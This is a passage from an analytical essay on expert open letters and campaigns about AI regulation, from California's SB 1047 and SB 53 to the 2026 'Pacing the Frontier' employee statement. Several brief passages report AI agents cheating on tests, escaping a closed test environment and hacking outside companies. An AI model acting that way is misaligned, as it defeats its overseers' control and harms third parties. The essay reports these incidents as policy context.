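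On 9 September, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter supporting the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They thought it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for severe harms. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* gives a total of 113, including 37 who took the greatest professional risk because they worked for companies that opposed the bill. Hinton also signed as a former Google employee, so adding up the signatories of the three letters would count him three times.

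The bill's opponents were just as eminent. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, published the opinion piece *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (2024) in *Fortune* on 6 August. The same week, researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California signed a letter against the bill. Andrew Ng followed with *The Problem With California’s AI Bill* (2024) in *TIME*.

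Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, signed the *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* (2024) as a professor at New York University. Its list of 228 names begins with three Berkeley professors, but most of the others are founders, investors and engineers. At least four people appear twice.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the extinction statement, but their companies responded differently to the bill. Lovely (2024) reported in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that Google and OpenAI opposed it, and that OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate serious AI risks instead. Anthropic asked for extensive changes, including more freedom for developers to design their own safety plans, and later said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also built large models, supported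 the bill.

The companies' preference for a federal law was reasonable, since different rules in fifty states would be a nuisance. But Lovely, who supported the bill, noted that Republicans had promised to block meaningful federal legislation, so their preference was likely to mean no law for some time.

### What they disagreed about

The two sides disagreed partly about facts. The four professors thought catastrophic risks might emerge "within years, rather than decades". The University of California researchers called the bill's benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical", according to CalChamber (2024), the state's main business lobby. They also said that nobody had a scientific way to forecast AI risk or assess what a model can do.

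The academics who supported the bill replied that AI companies had already promised, at a summit in Seoul, to test their models for severe risks. This promise shows that companies thought such tests were possible, but not that the tests could reliably detect a model capable of catastrophe. Neither side estimated the probability of a catastrophe, so readers had little basis for judging whose forecast was better.

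Other disputes were about the bill's wording, and some had clear answers. Li warned that a compulsory "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, because programmers would fear losing the software they were building on. In the final text, the shutdown requirement applies only to copies the developer controls, so it doesn't affect a model that a student has downloaded. Lovely reported that Wiener had amended the bill to make this clear. Critics had also worried about criminal penalties for perjury, which Ng acknowledged legislators had removed.

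Some entrepreneurs threatened to leave California. Jeffrey Quesnelle of the start-up Nous Research wrote under the veto letter that his company had begun moving its offices out of the state. The four professors had already replied to such threats, saying that the bill would apply to every developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. Moving would therefore help a company only if it gave up its Californian customers.

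The dispute over the phrase "reasonable care" was harder to settle. Ng expected companies to hire "armies of lawyers" to work out what the bill required. Supporters answered that developers already had a duty of reasonable care under ordinary negligence law. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, thought the safest way for companies to avoid being sued would be to copy each other, so safety methods would stop improving. The academics predicted that liability would instead push companies to keep their methods up to date. Both effects are plausible, and the bill's text can't show which would have been stronger.

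Ng and the academics disagreed about who should bear the cost when someone misuses a model, and better drafting could not have resolved this. Ng compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. He argued that legislators should regulate applications like the blender instead of the motor, because the motor's manufacturer can't control what customers build. The academics asked what the "application" is when a criminal uses a model to cause massive damage. They wanted the cost to fall on whoever was best placed to prevent the harm, which could include the model's developer.

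Li's most persuasive argument was about universities. She conceded that academic models were too small for the bill to cover, but argued that students and researchers depend on models that large companies release openly, and that those companies might stop releasing them. The academics on the other side accepted that liability might discourage some open releases, and thought it should where the risk was real and unreasonable. Both groups therefore expected fewer open models, but they disagreed about how many would be lost and whether the extra safety was worth it.

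### Godfathers, a godmother and a committee's staff

Politicians on both sides relied heavily on experts' reputations. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, opposed the bill and referred people to Li, "viewed as California's top AI academic and researcher", according to a copy of her statement on Longterm Wiki. Wiener's office called Hinton and Bengio the "top two most cited AI researchers of all time" and the "Godfathers of AI" in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* (2024).

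Neither description helps anyone judge whether $100 million was a sensible threshold or how a jury would interpret "reasonable care". Lessig was the only lawyer among the most prominent names, and politicians and journalists gave him far less attention than the computer scientists.

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two Democratic members of Congress from California, told the Assembly's speaker that they had consulted the science committee's minority staff, mostly scientists, engineers, and legal and policy experts. They also cited the 2023 Mozilla statement on openness, and testimony to Congress by Emily Bender that they said contradicted many of the bill's assumptions. The Mozilla statement had been issued for a different purpose, and some of its signatories may not have agreed with its use against SB 1047. Lessig, one of the signatories, had co-written the professors' letter in favour of the bill.

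Business groups also used academics' statements. CalChamber presented Li's article and the university researchers' letter alongside its own objections, which made an industry-led campaign look broader.

The press disclosed conflicts of interest inconsistently. *Fortune* introduced Li's article with her nickname and didn't mention that she had founded an AI start-up. Lovely pointed out that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which was leading much of the opposition, had recently backed the start-up. In its report on the veto, *Fortune* did describe the company, World Labs, and the $230 million it had raised. A comment under the veto letter accused the bill's supporters, in turn, of setting up companies to profit from it, but named none. Readers should have been told about Li's investors, though having them doesn't make her argument about universities wrong.

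The opponents did not persuade the state legislature. In an analysis for its members, the California State Assembly called the bill's requirements "not onerous" and said the bill had generated a good deal of "misconception". Both chambers passed the bill, so the opponents then needed to convince only Governor Gavin Newsom.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, a day before his deadline. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest models, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was making critical decisions, handling sensitive data or operating in a high-risk setting. Finally, he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can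 do.

The second reason is close to Ng's argument for regulating applications, and the third resembles Lofgren and Eshoo's complaint that the bill lacked an evidentiary basis. The first is odder because, if small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the obvious remedy is to regulate more developers. Li had also called the size threshold arbitrary, but she wanted to protect small developers and universities, so she would presumably have liked that remedy even less than the bill.

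In his veto message, Newsom didn't mention open-source software, harm to academic research or companies leaving the state, although these took up much of the opponents' letters. He agreed with the bill's supporters that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe and might have to act without Congress. He cited no letter and named no scientist. The message is therefore weak evidence that any of the letters changed his mind, particularly since technology companies, Pelosi and other members of Congress had been lobbying him.

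Wiener complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the governor's office hadn't raised these points while there was time to change the text.

### The working group and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar would help the state develop better rules. In *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), the California Governor's Office called them "the world's leading experts" on generative AI and introduced Li as the "godmother of AI". Chayes is a dean at Berkeley. Cuéllar is a former California Supreme Court judge, but the announcement stressed his membership of a National Academy of Sciences committee on computing. Newsom had chosen Li, one of the bill's most prominent opponents, but none of the four professors who had written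 in its favour.

The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report on 17 June. The California Governor's Office (2025) presented the final report as a framework for "workable guardrails". The report favoured making developers disclose more about their safety practices, protecting whistleblowers, collecting reports of dangerous incidents and having outsiders check companies' claims.

Senator Scott Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. It first focused on whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster that had also been part of SB 1047. In July he added a requirement that large developers disclose their safety practices, and his office linked the bill to the working group's report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The announcement from the California Governor's Office (2025) included a joint statement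 by Li, Cuéllar and Chayes.

SB 53's requirements for companies are much lighter than SB 1047's. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), large developers must publish their safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. The law omits SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, its compulsory audits and its shutdown requirement. Late amendments weakened the bill further. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and kept companies' risk assessments of models they use internally out of public view.

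### Did the appointed group achieve more than the letters?

The sequence of events suggests that the appointed group had more influence than the letter writers. Letters from Turing Award winners supporting SB 1047 did not get it signed, whereas a bill presented as following the group's advice became law within four months of its report. Unlike the letter writers, the group was answering a request from the governor, who could veto bills, and it could suggest new rules instead of only supporting or opposing a finished text.

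But most of SB 53 was foreseeable before the group existed. In August 2024, Lofgren and Eshoo, while opposing SB 1047, said they supported its whistleblower protections and its plan for CalCompute, and welcomed its public reporting requirements. All three ended up in SB 53. Wiener could have written a similar bill by keeping the parts of his old one that its opponents liked.

Newsom also chose the group's leaders after deciding what he disliked about SB 1047. If he then accepted their advice, it may be because he picked people who already agreed with him. The group's report also probably doesn't explain the smaller fine, since companies had a more obvious interest in lowering it.

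Comparing successive drafts of SB 53 with the March and June versions of the report would help to separate these explanations. A requirement that appeared in the report before it entered the bill would be good evidence of influence. Correspondence between Wiener and the governor's staff would be stronger evidence, especially if it showed that Newsom had refused to sign something until the group approved of it. The public timeline supports only the conclusion that the group probably influenced the disclosure rules and made the bill easier for Newsom to sign, because Li's name was now associated with it.

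The letters may have contributed too, since they helped make SB 1047 prominent enough that Newsom felt obliged to promise a replacement. The California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 warned that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, an argument that appears in Bengio's first International AI Safety Report. His work on that commissioned report may have been more useful to legislators than his signature on a letter.

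### Expert names in later state campaigns

Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Lessig later signed a joint letter for another California bill, SB 813, under which independent organisations would certify AI systems. In the letter, which the non-profit Fathom hosts, they called the bill the "most responsive, well-designed model yet". Their support for both bills is consistent, but a legislator can't tell from their signatures which approach they would choose if only one could pass.

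In September 2026, Wiener and four legislators from New York and Illinois issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). All five had led the passage of AI safety laws in their states. They called on the leading AI companies to negotiate an agreement on the pace of development, which third parties could verify. Their request resembles the 2023 call for a verifiable pause, but sets no fixed length or threshold.

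No scientist signed the statement, and the legislators quoted none. In 2024 Wiener had relied on Hinton and Bengio to show that the dangers were credible. Two years later, he and his colleagues could point to reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking real companies. Such incidents are better evidence than scientists' reputations that companies can lose control of their systems, but the statement describes no harm close to the mass casualties or $500 million in damage that SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

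The legislators were also asking for a voluntary agreement. After the 2024 veto, Wiener had complained that nobody can enforce companies' voluntary promises, which "rarely work out well for the public". He and his co-signatories explained that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, and said they still wanted state, federal and international measures.

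## The 2025 calls for red lines and for a ban on superintelligence

On 22 September 2025, a week before Newsom signed SB 53, more than 200 people called for an international agreement on what AI must never do. A month later the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed. The organisers of both texts sought signatories well outside AI research, including former presidents, actors and a prince.

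### A deadline without a list

The Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN's 80th anniversary meeting in New York. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, organised the call with Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. The call's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), counts ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers among the signatories. Most of the laureates won their prizes for work outside AI.

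The signatories warned of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and AI that people can no longer control. They wanted governments to agree on red lines and have them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026, but they didn't say what the red lines should be.

Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* points out that many signatories of the 2025 call had also signed the 2024 statement from the Beijing dialogue, which set specific red lines against AI systems that copy themselves or seek power. But the new coalition was much more varied. Segerie, who runs CeSIA, wrote in an online discussion that including a specific red line would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". Even the core team was unsure how to word one, and the organisers preferred to leave that to later talks between scientists and diplomats.

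They left out the word "extinction" for a similar reason. One of the organisers explained in the comments under *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, their announcement on LessWrong, that most of the heads of state and organisations would not have signed a text centred on extinction. Policymakers also found losing control of AI more concrete. The omission may have helped with some AI experts too. Gary Marcus, who had not signed the 2023 extinction statement, signed this one.

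Even with these concessions, the work took far longer than the team expected. Some members had thought they could finish within ten days of the AI summit in France. The organiser who gave this account had been less optimistic, but the work still took about ten times as long as he had estimated.

### Would the examples work as rules?

The campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, lists examples of possible red lines without endorsing any of them. Governments might prohibit AI from making nuclear launch decisions, from posing as a human without disclosing that it is an AI, or from significantly improving itself without explicit human authorisation.

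The last example shows how much work remains. A commenter on the LessWrong announcement noted that AI companies already use AI to write code and evaluate models, so a rule would have to specify how much automation is too much. Requiring a person to approve each step might not help if that person approves everything. Segerie replied to such complaints that engineers in aviation and nuclear power work to a maximum yearly chance of disaster. That number is somewhat arbitrary, but having a limit matters more than exactly where it is. This is a good reason to negotiate a threshold, though engineers can estimate how often a jet engine fails much better than anyone can estimate how often an AI system will escape control.

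Another commenter questioned one of the campaign's historical precedents, the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty had no means of verification, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. The organiser agreed and said this was why the text mentions verification and enforcement.

### The end of 2026

The organisers had suggested that states could endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and define them more fully at the UN's meeting in Geneva in July. A General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by ministers could then open negotiations on a treaty by the end of the year. Even if governments had kept to this timetable, they would only have started negotiating by the date when the signatories wanted enforcement to be working.

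The campaign reports contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries and six workshops in its first six months. It says the same six dangers came up independently at every workshop, and takes this as a sign of potential convergence. This is weak evidence because four of the six dangers were already among the examples the campaign published at its launch, and The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes the participants in its sessions as "curated groups of experts".

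Governments now talk about AI more. Speakers from 128 of 194 delegations raised it at the General Assembly in September 2026, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Security Council also held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. But at that meeting the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Trump had just told the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Transformer had predicted at the launch that American opposition would be the main obstacle.

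The United States and China have made a narrow deal on AI incidents, which is much less than the signatories wanted. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, also called for international red lines in September 2026 and asked "where is the action?" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). On 24 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews, 2026, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*). A framework finished at the end of that year would come almost eleven months after the signatories' deadline, which now looks certain to pass without an agreement.

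### Two conditions for lifting a ban

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, is far more specific about what to stop. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" until there is both a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in".

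To meet the condition about consensus, scientists would have to answer a factual question, whether people can control such a system. The condition about the public depends on what people want, so the ban would remain if every expert thought superintelligence was safe but most people didn't want to live alongside it.

FLI didn't say how to measure either condition. It didn't specify who counts as a scientist, what proportion of them makes a consensus, or whether the public means Americans or everyone. It also didn't say whether a poll, a referendum or a legislative vote would show buy-in. Depending on the standard, the prohibition could last a few years or be permanent. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, a sceptical reader asked whether any technology since fire had met both conditions. In 2017, by contrast, FLI had required 90 per cent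 support for each Asilomar principle.

Dean Ball, the main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, debated the proposal with Max Tegmark in *Superintelligence*, a podcast from The Cognitive Revolution. He called it "nebulous". He argued that legislators would have to define superintelligence, and that their definition might also ban a system that solved the open problems in mathematics and sped up science without threatening anyone. He also objected to the condition about consensus, arguing that researchers can't find out whether such a system is safe without building at least large parts of it. Somebody would therefore need an exemption from the ban, which he said would give them a monopoly on a very powerful technology.

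Tegmark replied that the law wouldn't need to define superintelligence. Companies would have to satisfy independent experts with no financial stake that a system wouldn't cause certain harms, as drug companies must before selling a medicine. If a company couldn't show that its system would stay under control, the regulator would reject it.

As Ball pointed out, this is licensing rather than a ban. It is easier to implement because a regulator can count a panel's votes. But a panel's approval isn't a broad scientific consensus, and Tegmark's procedure doesn't include a step for getting the public's agreement. Russell, one of the first signatories, also played down the demand. In The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, he describes it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", although he had signed a call for "a prohibition".

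Other supporters thought the vagueness was acceptable. Thezvi reports that the writer Scott Alexander defended declaring a shared aim first and working out a policy afterwards. Tegmark gave the example of child labour, which people rightly wanted to ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to carry out. He added that he would have stayed silent if the signatories had said nobody should ever build superintelligence, because the "until" was what worried him. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed and had assumed the "until" was a concession to people like Ball.

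Alexander's defence suits FLI's stated purpose of creating common knowledge that many people oppose a rush to superintelligence. It wouldn't justify citing the signatures as support for a particular law, since Tegmark's licensing system and a permanent worldwide ban would both be consistent with the statement.

### From 800 names to 71,390

The ten names at the top of the list were Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Russell, Steve Wozniak, the businessman Richard Branson, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and the former Democratic congressman Joe Crowley. Only the first three are AI scientists. The actor Stephen Fry, Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan, also signed. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development*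 (2025) counts five Nobel laureates, including Hinton, and three members of the European Parliament among the signatories.

The list of signatories grew quickly. The Nation (Thailand)'s *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800 at release, and by that evening FLI claimed more than 15,000, according to Akhil. Thezvi recorded 32,214 when he wrote about it, and Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later put the total above 50,000. By July 2026 it was 71,390, including 5,000 people who had signed the same petition through the campaign group Ekō.

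Nearly all of this growth came after release, when anyone could sign, so the total is a better measure of public interest than of expert opinion. The Red Lines organisers invite only people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement" and review each submission. Their count of prominent figures has risen from just over 200 to just over 300.

### What company employees would sign

Employees of AI companies were much more willing to sign the Red Lines call than the superintelligence statement. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* and the campaign's main page together name at least six people from OpenAI, nine from Anthropic and 17 from Google DeepMind. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. The chief executives of the three companies did not sign. Only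 two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the superintelligence statement at its release, according to SiliconANGLE.

The most likely reason is that the two texts would affect employers differently. Someone at OpenAI can support unspecified red lines without opposing any current project, and the Red Lines website cites the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as early versions of what the campaign proposes. But several of these companies openly aim to build superintelligence, so an employee who signed FLI's statement was asking the government to stop the company's main project. The comparison is limited because the Red Lines list includes people who may have joined after the launch, and neither organiser has published how many employees it approached. Company employees issued their own statement in July 2026.

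The Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, is an exception. The company and its founder both signed the Red Lines call, and the host of The Cognitive Revolution says Zhipu's chief executive signed the superintelligence statement. Sam Altman and Elon Musk did not sign the superintelligence statement, but they are easy to mistake for signatories because FLI displayed warnings by both men alongside it.

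### Unions, churches and campaign groups

FLI next sought the support of organisations. In January 2026 about 90 people, including church leaders, trade unionists, conservative academics and progressive campaigners, met at a hotel in New Orleans without knowing who else had accepted the invitation. According to Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, the coalition had written a declaration in several earlier workshops and met there to ratify it. This process was closer to Asilomar's than to that of the superintelligence statement.

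FLI released the Pro-Human AI Declaration on 4 March. Its 33 principles include labels that tell people when they are dealing with a bot, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives responsible for certain serious harms. Its website, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Progressive Democrats of America and the consumer group Public Citizen among its supporters. Bannon, Beck and Rice endorsed it as individuals, as did Bengio, Russell, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, and Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the technology industry who leads the Signal Foundation.

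Many of these groups represent people who are worried about their jobs or their children, and the principles cover both. A union's endorsement may carry more weight with politicians than a professor's because unions have members who vote. But FLI doesn't say whether any of the groups consulted their members, so the endorsements are mainly evidence of what the organisations' leaders think.

### Legitimacy or expertise?

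Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, is proud of the coalition's range. "This is the only issue where you've got Steve Bannon and Ralph Nader" on the same side, he said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, also naming Beck and Senator Bernie Sanders. On this view, superintelligence would affect everyone, so everyone is entitled to a say in whether companies build it. Kokotajlo added a practical reason, recalling that people at OpenAI used to say the company needed to win over the public or it wouldn't be allowed to build human-level AI.

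A commenter on the Red Lines announcement objected that winning a Nobel prize or leading a country doesn't mean a person understands AI. Readers of a mixed list may also struggle to tell what the experts on it think. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety at least listed AI scientists separately from other notable figures.

Both arguments are partly right, because FLI's two conditions require different kinds of evidence. Prince Harry's signature is not evidence of whether a superintelligent system would obey its makers. He is as entitled as anyone to say that he doesn't want one, but a poll is a better guide to public opinion than the signatures of a few hundred celebrities and politicians. In FLI's own survey of 2,000 American adults, 64 per cent wanted no superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or wanted it banned outright. Only 5 per cent supported developing it without regulation. Tegmark told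 Ball that 95 per cent of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence. If he meant this survey, he was counting everyone outside that 5 per cent as an opponent, including people who had no opinion.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) polled 1,004 likely voters for the declaration (*New Poll*, 2026). The most popular principle, with 83 per cent support, was that humanity must remain in control of AI. Few people would argue for the opposite, so the result is little evidence of how voters would feel about a law that made AI products more expensive or delayed them.

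Politicians' signatures can help a campaign in a way that a poll can't, even if the politicians have no technical knowledge of AI. When Bannon and Rice sign the same text, a Republican or Democratic legislator can see that supporting it won't necessarily look like joining the other side.

The coalition's breadth may hide how little its members agree on. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that FLI's new partners don't necessarily share its most extreme fears. It also reports that research by the Seismic Foundation, an AI safety group, found that the public ranks existential risk below job losses and damage to relationships. A coalition formed around jobs and children could therefore break up if companies dealt with those concerns and kept building more powerful systems.

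Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told the Inquirer that the money flowing to opposing AI camps had polarised the field, so that policymakers either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, push back against it. She signed the Red Lines call and her organisation endorsed the declaration, so she doesn't object to broad coalitions as such. But FLI was also spending up to $8 million on advertisements that spring. If she is right, a campaign can gather supporters from both parties and still make the subject more partisan.

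## The July 2026 statement by employees of frontier AI companies

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees published a statement asking the US government to help develop ways to slow AI down if that became necessary. Employees had signed several of the earlier statements, but usually in small numbers and alongside more famous people. In 2024, employees who wanted to warn the public were far more isolated.

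### Thirteen signatories in 2024

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies know much about the risks of their systems that outsiders don't, and have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They said employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. Whistleblower laws offered little protection because they focus on illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

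The signatories asked the companies for four commitments. The first was not to ban criticism about risk or punish critics through their vested shares and other benefits. The second was to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. The third was to let the signatories raise concerns openly, as long as they protected trade secrets. The fourth was not to retaliate against anyone who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

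Six of the 13 signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name. OpenAI had just faced controversy over the agreements it asked departing staff to sign, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) recounts. Endorsements from Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell gave the letter some of the credibility that anonymous signatories couldn't.

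### A request for brakes

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is about 150 words long. The signatories write that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They say society may need "the option to buy time", but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, though they don't ask anyone to slow down now.

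A private agreement between the companies could be illegal, which gave the employees a practical reason to take this request to a government. Two signatories, Stephanie Chan of Google and Geoff Penington of OpenAI, mentioned antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors. A government can permit such a deal or impose the same limit on everyone.

The statement doesn't describe the tools, but some signatories made suggestions in comments on its website. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI would start by making companies disclose more about the models they train and use internally. Dawn Song of Meta wanted any limits to depend on measured risk, since arbitrary thresholds could stifle innovation without making anyone safer. In its work on verification, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that opposes building superintelligence, found that a model's internal calculations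 can be reproduced exactly if a company reports enough detail about them. An inspector could then repeat part of a computation to check whether the company described it truthfully.

### The employers' part

Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The day after it was published, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI development, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

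OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI said AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Anthropic had called on 4 June for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, so its employees were asking for something their employer already wanted. A week before the statement appeared, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a closed environment and hacked outside companies. The incident may have persuaded some people to sign, but Anthropic had made its proposal seven weeks earlier.

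The 2024 signatories were criticising their employers, whereas the 2026 signatories had their employers' support. Signing was therefore much safer, so the list is better evidence of what senior people were willing to endorse than of how many employees would defy their managers. The senior signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, two senior executives from Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei with several of his Anthropic co-founders. Neither Altman nor Demis Hassabis is among the prominent names, and Elon Musk's xAI is absent.

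### Who is on the list

The number of signatories rose quickly. On 28 July the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list with 1,134 entries. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 1,324 signatories on 2 August, including OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

In the 28 July copy of the statement, 533 signatories worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta. The other 18 came mainly from smaller companies such as Thinking Machines. The named signatories include recruiters, salespeople and a content producer, so the list isn't limited to AI scientists.

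Just under a quarter of the entries, 267, are anonymous and show only an employer. That is a smaller share than in 2024, when nearly half the signatories hid their names, but still a lot of people for a statement that their own companies supported. Some may have feared a future manager, or the public, more than their current boss. Anonymous entries add to the total but do less to create common knowledge, because colleagues can't tell who signed. They also do little to persuade a hesitant employee who would sign only after seeing particular people do so.

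One OpenAI employee appears under his online name, Roon. He said he had signed with his real name, but that the organisers thought the pseudonym was "cooler".

### What share of employees signed?

Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, estimated signing rates on the evening of 28 July. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he searched the website for each company's name and divided the number of results by the number of employees shown on LinkedIn.

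| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The number of signatures is the more reliable part of these rates. Searching a web page can count someone twice if their employer appears again beside a comment, but the copy saved that day gives similar totals, which would put the rates at 9.6, 3.2 and 1.9 per cent.

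The LinkedIn figures are much less reliable. People write their own profiles, so the site may count contractors and former employees and miss staff who have no profile. The Google figure is worse because it seems to mix two groups. Google has far more than 10,219 employees, so that number probably covers only DeepMind, but the signatories include people from other parts of Google, such as a security officer at Google Cloud. If the LinkedIn number is right, fewer than 1.9 per cent of DeepMind's employees signed, and the rate for the whole of Google would be a small fraction of 1 per cent.

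The gap between Anthropic's signing rate and OpenAI's is too large to be an error in LinkedIn's employee counts. The rates would be equal only if OpenAI had about 3,600 employees, roughly a third of the number on LinkedIn. The gap could exist because Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI, because its chief executive had signed, or because the organisers had more contacts there.

The rates can't show how many employees agreed with the statement, because nobody outside the campaign knows how many were invited. Thezvi thought the organisers had focused on senior people and that far more than 4 per cent of the best-known employees had signed.

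### What the signatories disagree about

By the end of 28 July, 70 signatories had published comments, which show that they understood the request in different ways. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Micah Carroll thought governments might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development.

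Other signatories doubted that anyone should use the tools they were asking for. Danny Sawyer of Google expected pacing to be extremely difficult and thought it could do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a researched plan to one improvised in a crisis. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced.

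They also disagreed about the government's role. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take, or whether automated research was the right thing to pace, and he hoped the tools would not be "expansive or excessive". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, valued the statement for establishing common knowledge, and wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately.

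In 2025, Dean Ball argued against the call to prohibit superintelligence, partly because it was vague. He has since joined OpenAI and signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which is also vague about its methods. He said he didn't know whether slowing AI would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan.

Gao, Sawyer and Ball could all sign the statement because it is about having an option, which people can want for opposite reasons. They would probably disagree if a government proposed using the option. Only a small minority of signatories chose to write comments, so the comments show the range of opinion but not how many signatories held each view.

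### Too soft, or as strong as possible?

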